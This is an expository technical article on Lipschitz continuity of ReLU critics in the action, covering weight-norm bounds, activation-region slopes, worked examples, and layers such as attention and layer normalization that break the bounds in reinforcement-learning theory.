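# Lipschitz continuity of ReLU networks in the action, and its role in learning bounds for control

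## What does it mean for a class of functions to be Lipschitz in the action?

A function is Lipschitz continuous if its output never changes by more than a fixed multiple of the change in its input. The smallest multiple that works is the function's Lipschitz constant, usually written $L$. A straight line with slope 3 has Lipschitz constant 3. The function $\sqrt{x}$ is not Lipschitz continuous on the interval from 0 to 1, because its slope grows without limit as $x$ approaches 0.

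When a function takes several inputs, one can require the property for just one of them. In the theory of learning to control machines, that input is often the action: the torque on a robot's joint, say, or the angle of a steering wheel. A function is Lipschitz in the action if, with everything else fixed, a small change in the action can change the output only by a proportionately small amount. Learning theorems for continuous actions often assume this of every function that the learner might choose, with the same constant for all of them. Feedforward ReLU networks with bounded weights meet the assumption. (Such a network alternates matrix multiplications with the function $\max(0,x)$, the rectified linear unit or ReLU.)

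A single network can be Lipschitz in the action even if no single constant works for every network in its class. The class can also share a constant when the function the learner is looking for isn't Lipschitz.

### States, actions and Q-functions

Reinforcement learning is the study of how to choose actions one after another to collect as much reward as possible. Its standard model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. At each step the system is in a state $s$, such as the angles and speeds of a robot arm's joints. The controller chooses an action $a$, such as a torque for each motor. The system then moves to a new state, partly at random, with probabilities that depend only on $s$ and $a$. The controller also receives a reward, a number that measures how well the step went. A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100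 steps away counts for about 37% of the same reward now. Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018) is the standard textbook for these terms.

A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a distribution over actions, for each state. The Q-function of a policy $\pi$ is the discounted reward to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$ once and following $\pi$ from then on:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t \;\Big|\; s_0=s,\ a_0=a\Big].$$

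If no reward exceeds $R_{\max}$ in absolute value, the discounted sum of rewards is at most $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 when $R_{\max} = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$.

A policy is greedy with respect to a Q-function if in every state it takes an action with the highest value. In chess, it can find that action by checking every legal move. But a motor that accepts any torque between −2 and 2 newton-metres has infinitely many possible actions, so the controller can't try them all and the data can't contain them all. If the data come from random exploration, they will almost certainly not include the exact torque that a greedy policy chooses, so its value has to be estimated from nearby torques.

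The learner doesn't know the Q-function, so it picks an approximation from a set of candidates, the function class $\mathcal{F}$. *Fitted Q-iteration in continuous action-space MDPs* (Antos, Munos and Szepesvári, 2007) studies an algorithm that learns a Q-function by repeated regression, and gives neural networks as an example of a function class. With the architecture fixed, each setting of the weights is one candidate. A network that approximates a Q-function is called a critic.

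### From one function to a whole class

Take one candidate $Q$ and freeze the state at $s$. What remains is a function of the action alone, and it is Lipschitz if some number $L$ satisfies

$$|Q(s,a)-Q(s,a')| \le L\,\|a-a'\| \quad\text{for all actions } a, a',$$

where the double bars stand for the distance between the two actions. Suppose $L$ is 5 per newton-metre. A controller that evaluates $Q$ only at torques 0.01 apart always has one of them within 0.005 of the best torque, so the best value on its grid falls short of the true maximum by at most 0.025. That guarantee is most of what the condition is good for.

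Gottesman, Asadi and colleagues (2021), in *Coarse-Grained Smoothness for RL in Metric Spaces*, write the constant as the supremum, roughly the largest value, of the change in output divided by the distance, over all pairs of points. For a differentiable function on a convex set (one that contains the straight line between any two of its points), this equals the largest length of the gradient, as Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) explain in their survey, *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*. The two can differ if the set is not convex. For example, a valve might accept settings from 0 to 1 and from 1.1 to 2, with $Q$ equal to 0 on the lower range and 1 on the upper. The gradient is 0 everywhere, but the Lipschitz constant is 10, because moving from 1 to 1.1 changes the value by 1.

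The Lipschitz constant in the action can differ from state to state, and it may be unbounded over the states. For example, if $Q(s,a) = s\cdot a$ with scalar $s$ and $a$, then at state $s$ the function is a straight line in $a$ with slope $s$, so its constant there is $|s|$. If the states range from −10 to 10, then $L = 10$ works for all of them. If the states range over all real numbers, no single $L$ works, although $Q$ is Lipschitz in $a$ at each state. A function is Lipschitz in the action "uniformly in the state" if the inequality holds at every $s$ with the same $L$.

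The theory of ordinary differential equations treated two inputs unequally in this way long before reinforcement learning. An equation $x' = f(t,x)$ gives the rate of change of a quantity $x$ at time $t$. If $f$ is continuous and uniformly Lipschitz in $x$, the Picard-Lindelöf theorem guarantees exactly one solution from a given starting point, at least for a short time. The University of Washington's lecture notes *Ordinary Differential Equations* state the Lipschitz condition as requiring a single $L$ with $|f(t,x)-f(t,y)| \le L|x-y|$ for all $t$, $x$ and $y$. Replacing $t$ with the state and $x$ with the action gives the condition on $Q$. The notes also give the standard examples where the condition fails. The equation $x' = 2\sqrt{|x|}$, started at zero, has infinitely many solutions, because $x$ can stay at zero until any time $c$ and then grow as $(t-c)^2$. For $x' = x^2$, a Lipschitz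 constant exists only on a bounded range of $x$, much as $s\cdot a$ has one only for bounded states.

The last quantifier runs over the class. A class $\mathcal{F}$ is uniformly Lipschitz in the action if a single $L$ satisfies

$$|Q(s,a)-Q(s,a')| \le L\,\|a-a'\| \quad\text{for every } s,\ \text{every } a, a',\ \text{and every } Q\in\mathcal{F}.$$

Antos and colleagues require all their candidate functions to share one Lipschitz constant in the action, which is much stronger than requiring each function to be Lipschitz. For example, each function $n\max(0,a)$, for $n = 1, 2, 3, \dots$, is Lipschitz with constant $n$, but no single constant works for all of them. A single ReLU unit with a free weight generates all of these functions. So the neural-network class that Antos and colleagues use as an illustration, with the weights set "in all possible ways", does not in general meet their own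 Lipschitz assumption. The weights have to be bounded first. *Reinforcement Learning with Function-Valued Action Spaces for Partial Differential Equation Control* (2018) notes that the norms of the weight matrices then control the constant.

Bounding the outputs instead of the weights doesn't give the class a shared Lipschitz constant. If we cap each function at 1, the class becomes all $\min(1, n\max(0,a))$, with values between 0 and 1. But the slope just above $a = 0$ is still $n$, and as $n$ grows the functions approach a step that is 0 for torques up to zero and 1 for every torque above it. Functions that share a constant $L$ can't approach a step, because their limit also has constant at most $L$.

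A theorem may still let the Lipschitz constant depend on the approximation accuracy the learner wants. *Finite-Sample Theory for Fitted Q-Iteration When Actions Are Functions* (2026) fixes a class of functions for each level of accuracy before fitting. All functions in a class share one Lipschitz constant in the action, but that constant depends on the accuracy and may be larger for finer classes.

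These conditions apply to the function sets, not to the true Q-function. Antos and colleagues separately assume that the system's rewards and transition probabilities are Lipschitz in the action. They call the assumptions on the function sets less demanding because the user controls those sets. The user does not have the same control over the system, and Gottesman and colleagues describe a simple swimming task in which the optimal Q-function jumps as the action changes.

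### Neighbouring conditions

Several other kinds of smoothness sound similar, and it helps to have one measuring device for them. Haußmann, Çelikok and Kandemir (2026), in *Fitted Q-Iteration with Continuous Actions and Adaptive Data*, use the action modulus. For a function $Q$ and a distance $\sigma$ it is

$$\omega_Q(\sigma) = \sup\big\{\,|Q(s,a)-Q(s,b)| \;:\; \text{any state } s,\ \|a-b\|\le\sigma\,\big\},$$

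the most that a move of length $\sigma$ or less can change the value, in whichever state is worst. Being $L$-Lipschitz in the action, uniformly over states, means that $\omega_Q(\sigma) \le L\sigma$ for every $\sigma$.

Continuity in the action alone gives no such rate. On a closed and bounded set of actions, it guarantees that each state has a best action and that, within that state, the change in value shrinks to zero as $\sigma$ does. So if $Q$ is continuous, some grid of torques is fine enough in a given state, but continuity doesn't determine how fine the grid must be. If the function has a jump in the action, neither guarantee holds, and the modulus is never smaller than the height of the jump, however small the move.

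Hölder continuity sits between the two. It replaces the distance with a power of the distance,

$$|Q(s,a)-Q(s,a')| \le H\,\|a-a'\|^{\alpha}, \qquad 0<\alpha<1.$$

The standard example of a Hölder function that is not Lipschitz is $\sqrt{|a|}$, the same kind of function that breaks uniqueness in the differential equation. Between $a = 0$ and $a = 0.01$ it rises by 0.1, an average slope of 10; between 0 and 0.0001 it rises by 0.01, an average slope of 100. The slope grows without bound as the interval shrinks, so no $L$ works, but the Hölder inequality holds with $H = 1$ and $\alpha = 1/2$. To halve the guaranteed error, a Lipschitz function needs a grid twice as fine, and a Hölder function with exponent one half needs a grid four times as fine. Whether a function is Lipschitz also depends on how distance is measured, since $\sqrt{|a|}$ is Lipschitz with constant 1 if the distance between two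 torques is $\sqrt{|a-a'|}$.

A function has Lipschitz gradients if its slope changes at a limited rate. On a bounded interval, this is a stronger property than being Lipschitz. The function $a^2$ has Lipschitz gradients, since its slope is $2a$. The function $\max(0,a)$ is Lipschitz with constant 1 but doesn't have Lipschitz gradients, because its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at the origin. On the whole real line, $a^2$ still has Lipschitz gradients but isn't Lipschitz. This matters in control theory because the Q-function of a linear system with quadratic costs is quadratic in the action, so it is Lipschitz only if the actions are bounded. Haußmann and colleagues describe all these properties with an exponent $\beta$, which measures how closely a linear function can match the given one inside a small ball. Hölder functions have $\beta$ below 1, Lipschitz functions have $\beta = 1$, and functions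 with Lipschitz gradients have $\beta = 2$. A ReLU network in general has only $\beta = 1$, because its graph consists of flat pieces that meet at creases.

Joint Lipschitz continuity treats the state and the action as one input. For this one needs a distance between pairs, and Gottesman and colleagues build it from the two separate distances:

$$d\big((s,a),(s',a')\big) = d_S(s,s') + C\,d_A(a,a'),$$

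with a free weight $C$ that works as an exchange rate, so many radians of joint angle to the newton-metre. A function with joint constant $L$ under this distance has constant at most $LC$ in the action alone, as one sees by setting $s' = s$.

A function that is Lipschitz in the action need not be jointly Lipschitz in the state and action. Let $Q(s,a) = \operatorname{sign}(s)\cdot a$. At each state this is a line in $a$ with slope 1, −1 or 0, so it is Lipschitz in the action with constant 1, uniformly over all states. But it is discontinuous in the state, since for $a = 1$ the value jumps from −1 to 1 as $s$ increases through zero. Something similar happens when a robot balances a pole, where a push to the right helps if the pole leans right and hurts if it leans left. The action condition allows the jump because it only compares actions at the same state. If a function is uniformly Lipschitz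 in both the state and the action, it is jointly Lipschitz, because one can change the inputs one at a time and add up the two changes.

A neural critic usually receives the state and action as a single vector, so *Distributional value gradients for stochastic environments* (2026) gives conditions under which its critic is Lipschitz in that whole vector. A ReLU network with finite weights is always jointly Lipschitz, which is a stronger property than being Lipschitz in the action. For example, $\operatorname{sign}(s)\cdot a$ is Lipschitz in the action, but no such network can equal it because it jumps at $s=0$ when $a \neq 0$.

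Being Lipschitz in the action is different from being Lipschitz in the weights. Write the network as $f(\theta,a)$, where $\theta$ is the weights. For $f(\theta,a) = \theta a$, the constant in the action is $|\theta|$ and the constant in the weight is $|a|$. The action constant bounds how much the output changes when the action, such as a motor torque, changes slightly and the weights stay fixed, while the weight constant bounds the effect of a small change in the weights during training for a fixed action. Statisticians use the weight constant to replace an infinite class with a finite list of representative networks, since networks with nearly equal weights then have nearly equal outputs. *Markov Decision Processes of the Third Kind* (2026) proves a Lipschitz inequality in the weights and input together for a neural policy, with one constant that holds over a bounded set of weights and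 inputs.

### Narrow bumps and finite action sets

The class condition is mainly there to control tall, narrow bumps. Such a bump, as a function of the torque, equals $h$ at one torque $b$, falls in a straight line to 0 at distance $w$ on either side, and is 0 everywhere else. Its Lipschitz constant is $h/w$, so a bump of height 1 and half-width 0.01 has Lipschitz constant 100. If torques run from −1 to 1, the average value of this function is only 0.005. The bump will therefore have little effect on a regression that averages errors over randomly chosen torques, but a greedy policy will choose the torque $b$ at its peak.

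With a shared constant $L = 5$, a bump of the same half-width can be at most 0.05 high. The condition therefore allows narrow bumps but limits their height in proportion to their width, so a bump narrow enough to fall between the data points is also too low to matter much. Haußmann and colleagues build their hardest examples from the bumps that are still allowed. In these systems the average reward is one half everywhere except on a bump at an unknown place, and in the Lipschitz case the bump's height is $L$ times its radius.

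With finitely many actions the whole issue disappears from view. Put a distance of 1 between any two different actions, and suppose that every candidate function stays between $-B$ and $B$. Two values can then differ by at most $2B$, so

$$|Q(s,a)-Q(s,a')| \le 2B = 2B\cdot d(a,a') \quad\text{whenever } a\neq a',$$

and the class is uniformly Lipschitz in the action with $L = 2B$. With $B = 100$, as in the example with rewards of at most 1, this gives $L = 200$. Every bounded class meets the condition, which is why theorems about finite action sets have no reason to mention it. It also has no content there, because under this distance the value of one action carries no information about any other. When Haußmann and colleagues treat finite action sets as a special case, they use this same distance. Any two actions less than 1 apart are the same action, so the action modulus is exactly zero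 for every $\sigma$ below 1.

Discretizing a continuous torque doesn't remove the difficulty, at least if one keeps the ordinary distance between torques. On a grid with spacing $\delta$, two neighbouring torques may still have values $2B$ apart, so the automatic Lipschitz constant is $2B/\delta$. For $B = 100$, that is 2,000 at a spacing of 0.1 and 200,000 at a spacing of 0.001. This constant becomes too large to be useful as the grid gets finer, so a constant that doesn't depend on the spacing has to be assumed.

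### Norms and units

For an action with several components, such as the seven torques of a seven-jointed arm, the Lipschitz constant depends on the norm used to measure distance between actions. Luo and colleagues give a general definition with one norm for the input and another for the output. A Q-function returns a single number, so only the choice of input norm matters. Antos and colleagues use the 1-norm, which adds up the absolute changes in all components. Other choices are the Euclidean norm, which is the straight-line length, and the max norm, which is the largest absolute change in any one component.

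The Lipschitz constant of $Q(s,a) = a_1 + a_2 + \dots + a_d$ depends on the norm used for actions. If every component goes up by 1, the value goes up by $d$. The length of that move is $d$ in the 1-norm, $\sqrt{d}$ in the Euclidean norm and 1 in the max norm, and the Lipschitz constants are 1, $\sqrt{d}$ and $d$ respectively. For the seven-jointed arm they are 1, about 2.6, and 7. For any function of $d$ action components, the Euclidean constant is at least the 1-norm constant and at most $\sqrt{d}$ times it, and the sum reaches this upper bound. The choice among these norms therefore doesn't affect whether a function is Lipschitz, but it can change the constant considerably when there are many motors.

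The constant also depends on the units, because it is an amount of reward per unit of action. A constant of 5 per newton-metre is 0.005 per millinewton-metre. A programmer who rescales a torque range of ±40 newton-metres to run from −1 to 1 multiplies the constant by 40, from 5 to 200, and the robot behaves exactly as before. Doubling every reward doubles the constant too. Changing the action units does not change the product of $L$ and the diameter of the action set, which is the largest distance between two allowed actions. This product limits how much the value can vary over the range of actions in any one state. In the bound that Haußmann and colleagues prove for the Lipschitz case, the constant and the diameter appear only as this product.

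## Why is a feedforward ReLU network Lipschitz in the action?

A feedforward ReLU network with $H$ hidden layers turns an input vector $x$ into an output by the rule

$$f(x) = W_{H+1}\,\mathrm{relu}\big(W_H\cdots\mathrm{relu}(W_1x+b_1)\cdots+b_H\big)+b_{H+1}.$$

Each $W_k$ is a weight matrix, each $b_k$ is a vector of constants called biases, and relu replaces every negative entry of a vector with zero. For a critic, $x$ is the state and action stacked into one vector, and the output is a single number. We can prove that the network is Lipschitz by passing two inputs through it and bounding the distance between them after each step.

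### Two inputs, layer by layer

Take two numbers $x$ and $y$ and apply $\max(0,\cdot)$ to both. If both are positive, nothing changes. If both are negative, both become 0 and the difference vanishes. If $x$ is positive and $y$ is negative, the outputs are $x$ and 0, and they differ by $x$, which is less than $x-y$. In every case

$$|\max(0,x)-\max(0,y)| \le |x-y|.$$

Applying ReLU to each entry of two vectors never increases the difference between corresponding entries. Shrinking a vector's entries in absolute value never increases its 1-norm, Euclidean norm or max norm, so applying ReLU never moves two vectors further apart in any of these norms.

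A weight matrix can increase the distance between two points. The vectors $Wx+b$ and $Wy+b$ differ by $W(x-y)$, because the bias cancels. The norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector, so the new distance is at most $\|W\|$ times the old one. The formula for $\|W\|$ depends on how we measure length. For Euclidean length it is the spectral norm, for the max norm it is the largest sum of absolute values along a row, and for the 1-norm it is the largest such sum along a column. The row and column sums are simple to compute from the weights, while the spectral norm takes slightly more work.

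Each layer starts from the distance that the previous layer left, so the factors multiply:

$$|f(x)-f(y)| \le \|W_{H+1}\|\,\|W_H\|\cdots\|W_1\|\;\|x-y\|.$$

The product on the right is the weight-norm bound. *Reinforcement Learning with Function-Valued Action Spaces for Partial Differential Equation Control* derives it for every $p$-norm with $1 \le p \le \infty$. In that paper, an action is a function over space and the network has to be Lipschitz in the location where that function is evaluated, but the argument is the same. *Learning Neural Observer-Predictor Models for Limb-level Sampling-based Locomotion Planning* (2025) uses the Euclidean version, for a network with biases, to control the network's Lipschitz constant during training as part of a stability guarantee for robot locomotion.

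The only property of the ReLU that this proof uses is its Lipschitz constant of 1, so the proof also works for other Lipschitz activation functions. The constant of tanh is also 1. Luo and colleagues calculate 1/4 for the sigmoid and 1/2 for the softmax, correcting earlier papers that had given 1 for both. Each time the network applies an activation with constant $c$, the bound is multiplied by $c$. Their survey also proves rules for sums and stacked outputs. A residual block computes $x+g(x)$, so its constant is at most 1 plus the constant of $g$. Ten such blocks in a row, each with a $g$ of constant 0.5, give a bound of $1.5^{10}$, about 58.

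Nothing here depends on the data, on how the network was trained or on whether it is any good. Finite weights are enough.

### Separating the action from the state

The bound above covers changes in the whole input, but the theorems about continuous actions only compare actions at the same state. Write the first weight matrix as $W_1 = [\,U\;\;V\,]$, where the columns in $U$ multiply the state and those in $V$ multiply the action. The first layer then computes $Us + Va + b_1$. For two actions at the same state, $Us$ cancels along with the bias and the difference is $V(a-a')$, so

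$$|f(s,a)-f(s,a')| \le \|W_{H+1}\|\cdots\|W_2\|\;\|V\|\;\|a-a'\|.$$

Since $V$ is part of $W_1$, its norm is never larger and may be much smaller. If $U$ has norm 40, $V$ has norm 1 and the norms of the later matrices multiply to 5, the bound for the whole input is at least 200 and the bound for the action is 5. The state doesn't appear in the bound, so one constant holds at every state, as the theorems require, even if the set of states is unbounded.

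Some critics process the state alone for a few layers and append the action later. If the action enters at layer $k$, the earlier layers compute a function $h(s)$ that takes the same value for both actions, so only the action columns of $W_k and the later weight matrices enter the product. The argument uses no property of $h$, which could be an image encoder, a lookup table, or even discontinuous. If the network receives the action at two layers, the contributions of the two paths add up.

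Diffusion policies provide an extreme case. Such a policy produces an action by starting at a random point in the action space and moving it for a time $T$, partly at random, and the drift is the function that gives the systematic part of the motion. Vu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Expressivity and Statistical Trade-offs in Diffusion Policy Learning*, build a drift that pulls the point toward a good action:

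$$K\Big(\frac{h_s(x)}{1-e^{-KT}} - a\Big).$$

Here $x$ is the state, and $h_s$ is a ReLU network of size $s$ that approximates the best action in each state. The slope in $a$ is $-K$ everywhere, however deep the network is and however steep it is in $x$.

The Lipschitz constant in the action doesn't depend on the network's other inputs, for the same reason it doesn't depend on the state. For example, the critic in *Distributional value gradients for stochastic environments* also takes a random vector as input, so that it can produce samples of the future reward and not only an average. The same constant holds for every random vector, and averaging the samples can't increase it. Algorithms such as TD3 take the smaller of two critics' values to counter overestimation. This also preserves the bound, because if two functions each change by at most $L\|a-a'\|$, so does their minimum.

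### The network as a patchwork of flat pieces

There is another way to see all this, and it gives the exact constant instead of a bound. For a given input, each hidden unit is either on, and passes its input through, or off, and outputs zero. The list of which units are on is the activation pattern. As long as the pattern stays the same, the network is a linear function plus a constant. Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2019), in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, write this out. On the region of inputs with pattern $\epsilon$,

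$$f(x) = W_\epsilon x + b_\epsilon,\qquad W_\epsilon = W_{H+1}D_HW_H\cdots D_1W_1,$$

where $D_k$ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every unit of layer $k$ that is on and a 0 for every unit that is off. Multiplying by $D_k$ erases the rows of $W_k$ that belong to the units that are off. (The paper has "column" here, but with its own layout of the matrices it has to be the row.) Each region is a convex polytope, a set with flat sides. A network with $N$ hidden units has at most $2^N$ regions, which is a finite number even if it is about $10^{154}$ for the 512 units of a typical small critic.

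The Lipschitz constant is the size of the steepest slope among these regions. To see that it can't be more, draw the straight line between two inputs. The line crosses finitely many regions, in each of them the output changes by at most the size of that region's slope times the length of line inside it, and because the network is continuous the changes simply add up. To see that it can't be less, stay inside the steepest region and move in its steepest direction. So

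$$L = \max_\epsilon \|W_\epsilon\|.$$

This argument proves the Lipschitz property again without using the norm of any single layer, because a finite set of finite slopes always has a maximum. It also recovers the weight-norm bound, because $D_k$ only sets entries to zero and so has norm at most 1.

Replacing $W_1$ with $V$ gives the slope in the action on region $\epsilon$, which is the row vector $W_{H+1}D_HW_H\cdots D_1V$. The exact Lipschitz constant in the action is the largest norm of this vector over all regions. The vector's norm is its Euclidean length if actions are measured in the Euclidean norm, the sum of the absolute values of its entries if they are measured in the max norm, and the largest absolute value of its entries if they are measured in the 1-norm.

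Only activation patterns that hold on a region with nonzero volume count toward the Lipschitz constant. For example, $\max(0,a)-\max(0,-a)$ equals $a$, so its slope is 1 everywhere. At $a=0$ both units sit exactly at their thresholds, and treating both as on would give a slope of 2, but the function never has that slope. Luo and colleagues use the Clarke sub-differential at points where linear pieces meet. This generalized gradient consists of all weighted averages of the neighbouring pieces' gradients. A weighted average is never longer than the longest gradient in it, so these points don't raise the constant.

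Checking every region is impractical for a large network, and computing the exact Lipschitz constant is hard in general, although one can compute it by hand for two hidden units.

### A network with two hidden units

Let the state and the action both be single numbers, and let

$$f(s,a) = \max(0,s+a)+\max(0,s-a).$$

The first weight matrix has rows $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$, so its state column is $U=(1,1)^\top$ and its action column is $V=(1,-1)^\top$. The output matrix is the row $W_2=(1,1)$. There are four regions:

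- If both units are on, which happens when $s>|a|$, then $f=2s$ and the slope in the action is 0.
- If only the unit $s+a$ is on, then $f=s+a$ and the slope in the action is 1.
- If only the unit $s-a$ is on, then $f=s-a$ and the slope in the action is −1.
- If both are off, then $f=0$.

The exact constant in the action is therefore 1, while the weight-norm bound is $\|V\|\,\|W_2\|=\sqrt2\cdot\sqrt2=2$, twice as large. The matrix $V$ turns a unit change in the action into the vector $(1,-1)$, which has length $\sqrt2$. The output matrix $W_2$ stretches a vector by the full $\sqrt2$ only if the vector points along $(1,1)$, and $(1,-1)$ is perpendicular to that direction. The two changes cancel when both units are on, and when only one is on, the output changes by 1 or −1.

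If the state may change as well, the same bound is exact. The full first matrix stretches every vector by $\sqrt2$, and it maps a unit change in the state to $(1,1)$, the direction that the output matrix stretches most. In the region where both units are on, the network therefore has a slope of 2, entirely in the direction of the state, so its joint Euclidean constant is exactly 2. Using the joint constant in place of the action constant would overestimate the action constant by a factor of two, even with the joint constant computed exactly.

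With the max norm on the inputs, each matrix norm is the largest absolute row sum. The rows of the full first matrix and the output row all have absolute sums of 2, so the joint bound is $2 \cdot 2 = 4$. The rows of $V$ have absolute sums of 1, so the bound for the action is $2 \cdot 1 = 2$. The table also includes the 1-norm, which uses column sums instead.

| Norm on the inputs | Joint bound | Joint constant | Bound in the action | Constant in the action |
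|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Max norm (row sums) | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 1-norm (column sums) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

### From one network to the class

A learning theorem needs a Lipschitz constant that holds for every network the learner might end up with. If every network in the class satisfies $\|W_k\|\le B_k$ for each layer $k$, the weight-norm bound gives them all the constant $B_1B_2\cdots B_{H+1}$. Haußmann and colleagues define a ReLU class this way, with the maximum absolute row sum as the norm. Because their networks have no biases, inputs with entries of at most $X$ in absolute value also give outputs of at most $X\,B_1\cdots B_{H+1}$ in absolute value. Adding biases would change how large the outputs can get but not the Lipschitz constant.

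If even one layer's weights are unbounded, the networks no longer share a Lipschitz constant. Since $\max(0,cx)=c\max(0,x)$ for positive $c$, a scaling factor can be moved from one layer to another, so a network with tiny first-layer weights and a huge output weight is as steep as one with the sizes reversed. *Deep Spectral Q-learning with Application to Mobile Health* (2023) uses sparse ReLU networks, which have a limited number of nonzero weights, and caps their outputs at the largest possible discounted reward. It defines a constant for the class, the square of the $L$ used here, as the supremum of the squared change in output divided by the squared distance between inputs, over all networks in the class and all pairs of inputs. Without a bound on the weights, this supremum would be infinite despite the sparsity and capped outputs, because the capped ramps $\min(1,n\max(0,a))$ from the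 previous section need only five nonzero parameters each, however large $n$ is.

Gradient descent does not keep the weight norms small on its own. Rahaman and colleagues trained a ReLU network with six layers of 256 units on a sum of sine waves, using 200 evenly spaced points, and tracked the spectral norm of each layer. The network learned the slow waves first, and the norms grew as it fitted the faster ones. In another experiment, they fitted networks to a single sharp peak while capping the size of individual weights, and a looser cap let the networks fit higher frequencies. These were one-dimensional regression problems, not control tasks. Still, the growing norms fit the theory, since a steeper target requires a steeper network, which requires larger weights or weights that line up better.

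The simplest restriction is a cap on each entry of the weight matrices. It is sufficient, but the constant it gives can be enormous. Suppose every weight lies between −1 and 1, the action has six components, and the network has two hidden layers of 256 units. A row of $V$ has six entries, so its absolute sum is at most 6. A row of the second matrix has 256 entries, and so does the output row. In the max norm the constant in the action is at most

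$$6\times256\times256 = 393{,}216.$$

The class does contain a network this steep. If every weight is 1 and the biases keep all units on, the slope with respect to each action component is 65,536, so raising all six components together by a small amount raises the output by 393,216 times that amount. A typical trained critic will be far less steep, but the theorem's constant has to cover every network in the class.

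A constant of that size is nearly useless. With rewards of at most 1 and $\gamma=0.99$, two true values can never differ by more than 200, so an $L$ of 393,216 only says something about pairs of actions less than about 0.0005 apart. The narrow bumps that a Lipschitz class is supposed to keep low also fit in comfortably. Use 64 first-layer units for $\max(0,a-b+w)$, 128 for $\max(0,a-b)$ and 64 for $\max(0,a-b-w)$, where $a$ is one of the six components. Each second-layer unit can add up the outer two groups and subtract the middle one, which gives a triangular bump centred at $b$ with slope 64, and the output layer can add up 256 copies of it. With $w=0.01$ the result is a bump of half-width 0.01 and height 164, from a network whose weights are all 1, −1 or 0. (The zeros are the first-layer weights on the state and on the other five action components.)

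Depth makes things worse quickly. With $H$ hidden layers of width $m$, $d$ action components and weights of at most $M$, the row-sum bound is

$$d\,m^{H}M^{H+1}.$$

For width 256, six action components and $M=1$, the bound is 1,536 with one hidden layer, 393,216 with two, about 100 million with three and about 26 billion with four. The Euclidean version in Rahaman and colleagues has $\sqrt d$ in place of $d$ but also grows exponentially in the depth and polynomially in the width. Capping the row sums instead of the entries removes the dependence on width. If every row sum is at most 2, the bound is 8 for two hidden layers of any width and 2,048 for ten. Only a cap of 1 per layer keeps the bound from growing with depth.

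### Networks that grow with the data

For a fixed architecture, 393,216 is a constant. Many theorems, though, let the network grow with the number of samples $n$ to shrink the approximation error, and the weight-norm bound then grows too. If the width grows like $\sqrt n$, a network with two hidden layers, weights of at most 1 and six action components has a row-sum bound of $6n$, which is 60,000 for ten thousand samples and 6 million for a million. A guarantee in which the shared constant multiplies an error term may then get worse with more data.

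One solution, used in *Robust Actor-Critic Learning under Transport and Divergence Uncertainty* (2026), is to impose the Lipschitz condition on the functions and leave the weights mostly unconstrained. The paper's ReLU classes have a fixed Lipschitz bound $L_0$ and weights of at most $L_0$. The depth grows like the logarithm of $n$ and the width like $n^{d/(d+2)}$, where $d$ is the input dimension. This definition could exclude every useful network, so the proof has to show that some networks in the class approximate the target well. It builds one from the target's values on a grid, $L_0$ times the distance to each grid point, and trees that take minima and maxima of the results. Each term is $L_0$-Lipschitz, and minima and maxima preserve that bound, so the network's Lipschitz constant is at most $L_0$ however fine the grid is.

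The weight-norm bound can greatly overestimate the Lipschitz constant of a tree of pairwise minimums. A ReLU network can compute $\min(x,y)$ as $\max(0,x)-\max(0,-x)-\max(0,x-y)$. The largest absolute row sum is 2 in the first layer and 3 in the output layer, so each level of the tree multiplies the row-sum bound by 6, although the minimum has a Lipschitz constant of 1. A tree over 1,024 grid points has ten levels, so the bound is about 60 million times too large.

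Vu and colleagues take a similar route for the drift of a diffusion policy. They let the depth, width and largest weight of the ReLU network grow with its size, with the cap on the weights growing polynomially. They then use the piecewise-linear formula as a definition, requiring the action part of the slope to have norm at most 1 on every linear region. Multiplying the network by $K$ gives a class whose members all have Lipschitz constant at most $K$ in the action, uniformly over time and state. However, membership in this class can't be read off the weights. A cap on row sums is quick to check, but a cap on the slope has to hold on a very large number of regions, so a training procedure that enforces it needs a substitute condition that is easier to check.

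### Layers that break the global bound

The proof requires every step of the network to have a finite Lipschitz constant. Matrix multiplications have one, as do convolutions, which are matrix multiplications with repeated weights, but several common components don't.

Multiplicative layers are the simplest case. If a critic computes $g(s)\,h(a)$, a learned function of the state times a learned function of the action, and $g$ is unbounded, then no single Lipschitz constant in the action works for every state, as in the earlier example $s\cdot a$. Multiplying two features that both depend on the action can produce $a^2$, which has no Lipschitz constant on the whole real line even at a single state.

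Dot-product self-attention, the central component of transformer networks, multiplies its inputs in a less obvious way. Each input vector, or token, receives a weighted average of all the tokens, and the weights are a softmax of the dot products between them. The softmax itself is harmless, with its constant of 1/2, but the scores that go into it are products of inputs, and the resulting weights then multiply the inputs again. Take two tokens that are single numbers, the state $s$ and the action $a$, and let all the learned matrices be 1. The new value of the action token is

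$$\frac{a\,e^{a^2}+s\,e^{as}}{e^{a^2}+e^{as}},$$

and its slope in the action at $a=0$ works out to $\tfrac12+\tfrac{s^2}{4}$. For $s=10$ that is 25.5, and for $s=100$ it is 2,500.5. With $s=100$, moving the action from 0 to 0.05 is enough to raise the output from 50 to about 99, because the small change in $a$ shifts nearly all the attention onto the state token. The weights of this layer are all 1, so bounding the weights doesn't prevent it.

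Layer normalization causes a different problem. It subtracts the mean of a layer's features and divides by their standard deviation, so multiplying all the features by a positive number changes nothing. If a layer has the two features $(a,0)$, the normalized features are $(1,-1)$ for every positive $a$ and $(-1,1)$ for every negative one, so the network is discontinuous at $a=0$. Implementations avoid the division by zero by adding a small number $\varepsilon$ to the variance, which makes the Lipschitz constant finite but large. With $\varepsilon=10^{-5}$, a common default, the slope of each normalized feature at $a=0$ is about 158 in absolute value. Batch normalization is milder because, after training, it usually subtracts a fixed mean and divides by a fixed standard deviation, so it acts as one more matrix and one more bias.

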